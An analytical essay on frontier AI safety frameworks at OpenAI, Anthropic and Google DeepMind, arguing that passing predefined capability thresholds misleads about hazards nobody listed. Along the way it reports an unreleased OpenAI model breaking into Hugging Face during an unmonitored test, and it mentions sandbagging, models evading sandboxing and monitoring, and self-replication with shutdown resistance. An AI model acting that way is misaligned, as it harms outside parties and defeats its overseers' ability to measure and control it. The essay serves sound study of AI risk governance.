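# False reassurance from AI risks that no predefined threshold covers

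## What does it mean for an AI model to be below every risk threshold?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which severe risks it tracks in its most advanced models, at what level of ability it will act, and what it will then do. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, based on an idea from the research organisation METR. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write their own, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use.

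Under most of these policies, the developer lists a few hazards, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. It then tests each new model for the abilities that would make those hazards real. If the model has such an ability, the developer has to add safeguards. If the tests find that the model crossed none of the thresholds, the developer has a clean result. People may then conclude that the model is safe, even though nobody tested it for hazards missing from the list.

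In practice, an AI model "below every risk threshold" is one that did not show certain abilities in certain tests. The term "risk threshold" is often used loosely. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, reserves it for a limit on the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of accident data and AI developers have nothing comparable. Most developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk".

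### One model, from hazard to decision

OpenAI's Astra, which the company assessed in the summer of 2026, crossed a cybersecurity threshold, so its case includes every stage of the procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, sets the rules and names three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

For each category, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and using which model capabilities. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what AI would add to it, or they can start with what a model can do and ask how somebody could misuse it. In the less severe part of OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model, automation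 removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers and upsets the balance between attack and defence. In the more severe part, a single actor breaks into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI derives two capability thresholds, High and Critical, from the threat model. A tool-augmented model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal. A hazard that has both a threat model and a threshold is a listed hazard.

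OpenAI then runs automated tests. For each one, it has chosen in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or trials by outside laboratories. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined adversary could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's leaders. For major releases, the company also publishes results, usually in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards.

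OpenAI took several weeks to determine that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence on August 18, 2026, that the model might meet it. OpenAI ran further evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was the first of its models to do so.

The last stage is the required safeguard. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company announced the rewrite only when Astra seemed to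 be there already. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. By November, the company was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Suppose instead that Astra had scored low on everything. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group could then have concluded that the model had neither High nor Critical capability and recommended "no further action". That conclusion would rest on six thresholds, two in each of three categories. OpenAI assesses residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and safeguards, in a report that the framework requires only for models that have crossed a threshold. OpenAI has other policies for lesser or different harms, so "no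 further action" applies only to this framework, which covers the gravest harms.

### What the lists contain in late 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind organize their frameworks differently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated April 17, 2026. The table compares them with version 2 of OpenAI's framework. Its Google DeepMind entry lists the five domains that METR recorded for the earlier version 3.0. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

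| Framework | Listed hazards | What the developer does at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At High, adds safeguards before release; at Critical, adds them during development or halts |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Applies its own planned protections and argues in public about the remaining risk |
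| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (domains as in METR) | Carries out mitigation plans prepared in advance |

The lists overlap a good deal, but a model can be below every threshold in one framework and above a threshold in another. Anthropic's four thresholds include none for cyberattack, the hazard that stopped Astra at OpenAI. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* omits. OpenAI covers it instead in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal duties in California and the European Union. A claim that a model is below every threshold is therefore incomplete unless it names the framework and the version.

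The consequences of crossing a threshold have also diverged. Under its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to the second part unilaterally. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess overall risk and cover all its publicly deployed models, including those below the thresholds. Finding that a model is below every threshold therefore decides less at Anthropic than it does under OpenAI's version 2.

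### Three ways a clean result can mislead

The testers may have missed one of the model's capabilities. Drawing out a model's full ability is hard, and people keep finding better methods after release, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model may also perform worse in a test than it would in real use, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Developers do underestimate their models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Nobody was monitoring the model. The Next Web quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That mistake affected monitoring and need not have involved a faulty threshold test, but underestimating a model can also lead a developer to place it below a threshold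 it has crossed.

A second possibility is that the testers measured correctly and the developer set the threshold too high. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how capable a model can be while staying below one. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times the computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. A model that could do the work of half the research staff would still be below the threshold on the first test. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

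Google DeepMind took a step of this kind in April 2026, when it updated its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add what it calls Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment when a risk has become significant but before the model reaches a critical level. The height of a threshold also matters under European rules. The EU's Code of Practice, in the passage that METR reproduces, tells developers to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached, so every model under the Code is below some tier by definition.

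A model can also be below every threshold because the hazard it poses is unlisted, which is the case that matters here. An unlisted hazard is one without a threshold, whether nobody thought of it or the developer considered it and left it out. OpenAI considered nuclear and radiological weapons and left them out. It studies them as a "Research Category" and builds its models to refuse dangerous requests about them, but it has set no threshold. A model could become a real help to someone building a radiological weapon and still be below every threshold in OpenAI's framework.

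Better tests will catch a capability that earlier tests missed, and a developer can lower a threshold that turns out to be too high. Neither remedy helps with an unlisted hazard, because there is no score to correct. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks", and began to require a positive argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This was probably an improvement, but the argument still concerned only thresholds already on the list.

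The line between listed and unlisted risks is not always clear. One of Anthropic's headings, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", is broad enough to cover many specific dangers that nobody has described, whereas OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is fairly specific. A broad heading covers more risks, but it is harder to say what a test for it would be.

### The argument in steps

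The case that clean results give false reassurance about unlisted hazards has four steps:

1. The list is incomplete: at least one hazard outside it carries substantial risk.
2. A clean result gives no information about the hazards that are missing.
3. People nonetheless take a clean result as evidence that the model is safe overall.
4. They therefore take less care than they should.

Rejecting step 1 means accepting the completeness claim, that no hazard outside the list carries substantial risk. Developers do not present their lists as final. Anthropic writes that its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive", and Google DeepMind promises on its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* to develop the framework as it identifies new risks. But these admissions don't establish step 1, because the missing hazards could all be trivial. Whoever makes the argument has to show that a hazard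 carrying substantial risk is missing, or at least that one probably is.

Step 2 follows almost from logic alone, except that abilities tend to rise together. If a model fails at everything on the list because it is weak in general, it is probably also too weak to pose many of the dangers that nobody listed, so the clean result is some evidence about those dangers too. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the unlisted hazard draws on the abilities that the tests measured.

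Step 3 is a claim about how people behave, so it needs its own evidence. It is easy to overlook this and go straight from the first two steps to the fourth, but even serious flaws in the frameworks would not establish step 3. Developers often word their claims carefully. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy "in the areas tracked under the Preparedness Framework". A reader who keeps that qualification in mind is not misled. Experiments, surveys or records of past decisions could show whether journalists, customers, regulators and the developers' own staff keep it in mind or drop it.

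One version of step 3 does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If a procedure ends in "no further action" whenever the scores are low, the organisation may act as if those scores covered every risk, even if everyone in it knows they don't. This too needs checking against what the organisation does, since another team may handle risks that the framework leaves out under a different policy.

In step 4, "less care than they should" implies a standard for how much care is enough. The natural standard is the residual risk from listed and unlisted hazards together, which nobody can currently measure. An alternative is to compare people's behavior with how they would have behaved without the list. The two comparisons could give different answers, because people might be overconfident because of the list and still be more careful than they would have been without it.

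## Why are the lists of hazards short, and what do they leave out?

Developers keep the lists short on purpose. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI says it believes that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm, and it sets thresholds only for risks that meet all five of its criteria. The Frontier Model Forum describes four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework. These conditions explain much of what the lists omit, because developers considered some of the missing hazards and decided they did not qualify.

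### The conditions for getting on a list

| OpenAI's criterion | What OpenAI requires | Nearest feature in the Forum's account |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Credibility: a credible pathway to extreme harm, even an unlikely one |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
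| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severity and scale: severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or through that actor with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI | Heightened marginal risk: more danger than existing tools such as search engines already create |
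| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Velocity and irreversibility: sudden or permanent harm, usually without adequate warning |

The plausibility criterion excludes any hazard if nobody can yet describe how it would cause harm. That rules out hazards nobody has thought of, as well as some that people have discussed for years. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown, because the threat model was "not yet sufficiently mature". The Forum wants developers to allow for realistic advances without becoming too speculative, but people disagree about how much speculation is too much. A 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, judged it plausible that AI could cause human extinction by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale.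 Two writers in Breakthrough Journal think this is far-fetched, and ask why a system able to commandeer that much industry could not build more nuclear warheads instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold specifically for the greenhouse-gas route.

Unlike severity and speed, the measurability condition describes the state of the tests rather than the harm, and a hazard is no less dangerous because nobody can measure it. OpenAI gives both kinds of reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. It points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are grounds for thinking the risk is lower. It also says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, which is no evidence about the size of the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that one of his basic disagreements with the company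 is that the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody can name and measure.

The severity criterion removes harms that fall below a floor, and that floor varies widely. A cyberattack that cost $40 billion would be too small to meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm but large enough to meet the Forum's. It would be forty times the $1 billion floor in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for legal duties. That document also counts any incident that kills more than 50 people, whereas OpenAI's own framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. All these definitions are based on casualties and money, so a harm that consists mainly of something else, such as a corrupted election, has no obvious place in them, however large it is.

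The "net new" criterion excludes harms that people could already cause just as easily without AI. OpenAI defines it more broadly than the name suggests, because an old harm counts as new if AI makes it cheaper or brings it within reach of a different kind of actor. A fraud that used to need a call centre and now needs one person would meet this criterion, although it might not meet the one for severity. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in about 2021. If developers instead compare each new model with whatever is on the market at the time, every release raises the baseline for the next one, a problem that the Forum calls "risk creep".

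The last criterion excludes slow harms that people could still remedy. This is reasonable, because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied version 2, presents the five criteria as a way to pick out the capabilities for which the company most needs to prepare in advance, and preparation matters less when there will be time to respond. But people respond to a slow harm only if they notice it, and a hazard left off the list does not get the regular measurement that might have revealed it.

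A risk must meet all five criteria, so together they can exclude many more hazards than any one of them would alone. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but suppose that each criterion alone would admit four out of five serious hazards, and that failing one had nothing to do with failing another. Only about a third of the hazards (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would then pass all five. The real failures surely overlap, since a hazard with no clear pathway is usually hard to measure as well, so the share would be higher at the same pass rates.

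The Forum also suggests using its four features to decide whether a newly identified risk should be formally included in a framework. So if a team looks for new dangers and finds a slow, widely spread one, these criteria might well exclude it.

### The case for keeping the list short

A threshold is useful only if someone can test for it, and good tests take a lot of work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, explains that testers may need to retrain a model or write special prompts to see its full ability in a field. The company wanted specialists for each field and preferred to "go deep" in a small set of categories. Experts wrote its biological tests, which cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. A company probably could not do this for fifty hazards every time it releases a model.

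Broader lists exist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises a Chinese classification that includes "cognitive risks" and "ethical risks" among the dangers of AI applications. "Cognitive risks" might well include manipulation, but no tester could tell from that heading alone when a model had become too dangerous. This seems to me a good reason to have few thresholds.

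But it gives no guidance on which hazards should get them, and a developer that starts from what it can test will tend to choose the hazards with the best tests.

A short list also helps companies concentrate their effort. The Forum describes the frameworks as extra scrutiny on top of a company's ordinary risk policies, and notes that the nuclear, finance and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. The case for this separation may be even stronger in AI, because a general-purpose technology can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor can. The argument depends on the ordinary policies covering what the framework omits. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many harms below its severity floor, but those safeguards have no public thresholds that an outsider could check.

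One reason to keep the list short is that outsiders can check it more easily. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to manage every serious risk, but they can show that it has broken a promise to halt development at a stated level of ability. Developers have used only part of this advantage, because a short list is not much easier to check than a long one if its thresholds are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks for the organisation SaferAI and found that most define their thresholds vaguely. A typical threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without explaining how much help is meaningful.

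Defenders can also reply that a developer is free to amend its list, but OpenAI's record is mixed. The company published its first list in December 2023 and its second in April 2025. It announced the current rewrite sixteen months later, when much of the text still dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 revision mostly narrowed the list and added no field that the first had not covered. OpenAI dropped persuasion, took nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked group, and kept only self-improvement from a wider category called "model autonomy".

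In 2023, OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", with a dedicated workstream to add new categories. Version 2 provides for periodic reviews of the categories OpenAI already tracks or researches, but it no longer includes that workstream, which could make new hazards easier to miss.

### Are the likeliest catastrophes already on it?

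The omissions matter much less if people can predict the most serious dangers. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, co-wrote a study for Harvard's Belfer Center on how a large terrorist attack using AI might happen. The study counts an attack as large if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper observes that companies and government institutes worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks, and he thinks people can predict the routes to such an attack "without too much difficulty".

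Casper also expects that the attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. This is another argument for short lists. If he is right, the weak point is the protection against hazards that everybody has already named, and a developer that can add one more team might do better to have it strengthen that protection than look for new hazards.

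Casper's claim is about terrorism, however, which may be unusually predictable because attackers choose their methods, and often choose ones that have worked before or that experts have written about. Accidents and gradual side effects involve no such choice, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them. The evidence also varies by type of attack. Casper finds the events of 2026 convincing about cyberattacks, but he sees more uncertainty about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and there has been no major incident.

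The two writers in Breakthrough Journal argue more generally that new risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge. They say they have no special knowledge of AI and draw on long experience of arguments about climate change and nuclear power. Their example is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents often used methods that human hackers have used for decades. OpenAI had described something similar in its 2025 cybersecurity threat model, where it warned that a model with hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxing and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

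The breach gives some support to short lists, since the hazard belonged to a field that OpenAI was already tracking. But how familiar the hazard looks depends on how it is described. The techniques were old, but it was new for a company's own agents to attack an outside firm during a test. People can nearly always find a precedent after the event, but a developer needs to find it beforehand. The writers also claim only that new risks *usually* resemble old ones, and they don't count the exceptions.

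### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's three different public decisions about persuasion are a good example of how a company removes a hazard from its list and what happens to that hazard afterwards.

In December 2023, persuasion was one of four risk categories that OpenAI tracked, and it had four levels. A model at the low level could write something about as persuasive as a poor article, and one at the medium level could match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper. At the high level, it would match a person capable of changing opinion across a whole country. A critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI described as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The company reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could remove almost all of that effort.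 OpenAI's rules barred the company from deploying a model that still scored high after safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It wrote that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also pointed to its ban on using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of misuse, and its support for laws on labelling AI-generated content. It added that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criteria they failed.

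It is hard to tell which ones. OpenAI had already described a pathway to harm and a scale for measuring the ability. Influence campaigns are much older than AI, but the company's own point about cost seems to make cheap mass persuasion net new. Severity and speed are likelier reasons, because an influence campaign usually works gradually and its damage is hard to express in deaths or dollars. OpenAI's explanation does refer to its definition of severe harm. That might justify dropping the lower levels, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the critical level, since a weapon for controlling nation-states could presumably lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI might have come to believe that no model would reach that level, but it did not give this as a reason.

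Mowshowitz objected at the time that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, the status it gave to nuclear weapons. He accepted that society has to provide part of the answer, but did not think this excused the company. The 2023 version had included tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. In version 2, these abilities appear within two Research Categories, on undermining safeguards and on long-range autonomy, but no Research Category covers mass political persuasion.

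The removal of persuasion can also be defended without relying on the criteria. Fortune (2025) pointed out that persuasive ability is not necessarily dangerous, and cited work by researchers at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. This is true, but it does not distinguish persuasion from the hazards that stayed on the list, since biological knowledge also helps people develop medicines. OpenAI has since argued, more convincingly, that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations more effectively than testing beforehand. An influence operation depends on who uses a model, for what purpose and through how many accounts, and a test of the model alone would miss most of that.

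OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", a category that includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI stressed in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework*, which still omitted persuasion, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The return was also only partial. The new document sets out three tiers of ability each for cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Because it has no threshold, harmful manipulation remains an unlisted hazard at OpenAI, although the company now names it. However, the document is only a public summary of OpenAI's European framework, and the full version may contain the tiers that the EU's Code calls for.

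### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, an academic who studies how organisations deal with risk, opens *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) with this history. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls a risk an "orphan risk" if it matters to society but the companies' safety work is not organised to address it. He identifies four filters that determine which risks remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

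OpenAI's published criteria include the first two filters but not auditability or competitive cost, so Maynard is claiming that companies also select risks on grounds they do not state, which is harder to establish. He notes that there is little evidence that the risk of manipulation rose suddenly between April 2025 and May 2026, and concludes that the influence of regulators changed instead. The timing does fit a company that avoids costly commitments until the law requires them. It fits equally well with OpenAI's account that it reserves its own framework for the gravest harms and covers a wider range where the law does. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation in its own framework, which counts against any strong version of the claim about cost, although it also has to consider European rules.

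Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. At OpenAI, the gap has three main parts. Harmful manipulation appears in the legal document without tiers. Nuclear and radiological weapons appear there under the CBRN heading, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Loss of control now has tiers that cover autonomy, deception and self-improvement, although OpenAI describes most of that scheme as exploratory. So the law has led the company to name more hazards and to set tiers for one of the three.

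Maynard discloses that he developed an earlier version of the paper with Fable 5 and then spent three days rewriting it himself. Fable 5 is made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he studies. The documents he compares are public and dated, so readers can check the history, but the four filters are his interpretation of it.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies do not have to sign the Code, but signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. In April 2025, the month OpenAI dropped persuasion, Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft of the Code, which had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The Code's harmful manipulation category covers at least some of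 these risks.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a framework that covers "catastrophic risk" as the Act defines it. OpenAI's legal document measures the scale of this risk in deaths and property damage from a single incident. Election interference would rarely fit that measure, so the European list is probably why manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents.

The two sets of rules also seem to differ in how they treat hazards that nobody has named. The Code's instruction about tiers applies to each systemic risk that a developer identifies, so the list can grow. The Californian duty applies only to dangers that fit the statutory definition. Stelling and colleagues put California's penalty at up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, they can reduce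 their exposure to the penalty by promising less.

A list of hazards can stay short even when there is room to add to it. OpenAI describes a broad process for identifying systemic risks, which draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, but the process produced the same four categories that the Code names. Those may be the risks that matter most, or a company writing a compliance document may start from the regulator's list and see little reason to go beyond it.

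### Has anyone promised to look for the rest?

The most direct evidence comes from the SaferAI study, in which Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if the company did not mention the subject and 10% if it only acknowledged it. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the groups and another assessed the fourth, then two others reviewed all the scores.

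The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On identifying previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and none scored above 10%. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA came closest to a commitment. Amazon and G42 suggested that attacks by testers might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it may test for "emerging risks". The companies did slightly better on watching for new kinds of risk after release. Meta described periodic workshops and a way to add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments, but it starts that process only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so a less capable model could do a new kind of harm without triggering it.

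The researchers also scored companies on whether they explain their omissions, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. Cohere did say that it rejected nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks because studies of them are limited and often lack clear threat models. But weak research makes a hazard uncertain, not small. Stelling and colleagues criticize OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria without explaining why the excluded categories fail them. That criticism is fair for OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion, but not for its exclusion of nuclear weapons, which the company explained at some length.

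All these grades apply to documents, and practice could be better or worse. The researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. Conversely, Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper but received no credit for it, because the researchers could not tell whether the company still did it. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. They also set a deliberately demanding standard, so the low overall scores partly reflect how young the field is. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which the researchers disclose, but G42 scored no higher than 10% on unknown risks.

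A score of 0% therefore means that a company has not publicly promised to search for unknown hazards, but it may be searching anyway. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers search for them by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts in fields outside the current lists. It does not name these developers, and without a published commitment, outsiders cannot tell if one of them stops.

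## How much does a clean result say about total risk?

A clean result lowers the total risk from a model, but usually by a smaller proportion than it lowers the risk from the listed hazards. When the harms are rare, the total is close to a simple sum:

total risk ≈ listed risk + unlisted risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through a listed hazard and a 1% chance of causing one through an unlisted hazard. Adding these gives a total risk of 3%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where both catastrophes happen. If the two are independent, the error is only 0.02 percentage points.

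Suppose the developer's tests would catch nine out of ten models that were going to cause a listed catastrophe. If this model passes, the listed risk falls to about 0.2%. Nobody tested for the unlisted hazards, so the risk from them stays at 1% and the total is about 1.2%.

The total risk is now 1.2%, six times the 0.2% that someone would infer from the list alone. The tests were still worth running, since the total fell by three-fifths. But unlisted hazards now make up five-sixths of the risk, up from a third, so better tests for the listed hazards can achieve little more. Another tenfold improvement would cut the listed risk to 0.02% but the total only to 1.02%.

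The size of the mistake depends on how the unlisted risk compares with the remaining listed risk. If the unlisted risk were 0.01% and the remaining listed risk 0.2%, the total would be 0.21%, and a reader could safely ignore the difference. The arithmetic therefore shows how large the unlisted risk must be for clean results to mislead, but not whether it is that large.

### When a clean result changes the unlisted risk

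So far the unlisted risk has stayed at 1% whatever the tests found. It could also go down or up.

| Case | Listed risk | Unlisted risk | Total | Total ÷ listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Clean result, nothing else changes | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% | 6 |
| Clean result also signals a weaker model | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| Clean result leads to looser precautions | 0.2% | 2.8% | 3% | 15 |

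The third row applies when a model passes because it is weak in general. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, relies on the same link between abilities to argue that a model that crosses a known threshold may also have crossed others that nobody wrote down. The third row is much less plausible for a developer's newest and largest model, which may be below a threshold only because the threshold is high. For example, in its first *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A developer might also get a low score by removing dangerous biology from the training data, which would leave the model's other abilities largely unchanged.

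In the last row, the clean result leads the developer to relax precautions that had been reducing every kind of risk. If the unlisted risk rises above 2.8%, the total is higher than it was before testing. Only a large relaxation would raise the unlisted risk from 1% to that level. Dropping a set of general precautions entirely would do so only if they had been preventing about 64% of the unlisted risk that would exist without them (1 − 1/2.8). Wider use of the model could have the same effect, and 2.8 times as much use would be enough if unlisted risk grew in proportion to use.

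Some protections depend on the test results. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its more capable models safeguards that included automatic screening of conversations for weapons-related content and controls against theft of the model itself. Models below the relevant threshold received less extensive safeguards. Screening for weapons chemistry would do little against an unrelated danger, but protection against theft helps with almost anything a thief might do with the model. A model with a clean result therefore lacks some protection against unlisted hazards, though probably not enough to triple the risk. The last row is more plausible when a company decides that a model needs no monitoring at all, as happened in the OpenAI test that ended in the Hugging Face breach. We can't calculate from these figures how often clean results lead people to relax, because that depends on how people behave.

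### When the safety argument may be wrong

The 1% in the example was simply assumed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that helps to show what such a number consists of. The authors, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were writing about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Their point is that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the expert's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

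P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Safety reports usually give only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. For that reader, the total chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so if the disaster happened, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

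The chance that the report is seriously flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher than the retraction rate.

Their main historical case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. An influential analysis, a key part of the collider's safety report, found that the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety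 case. It relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only make that argument on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the annual risk was below one in a trillion. The safety case was flawed, but the collider was still safe as far as anyone could tell. The formula needs a separate value for P(X | not A) because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

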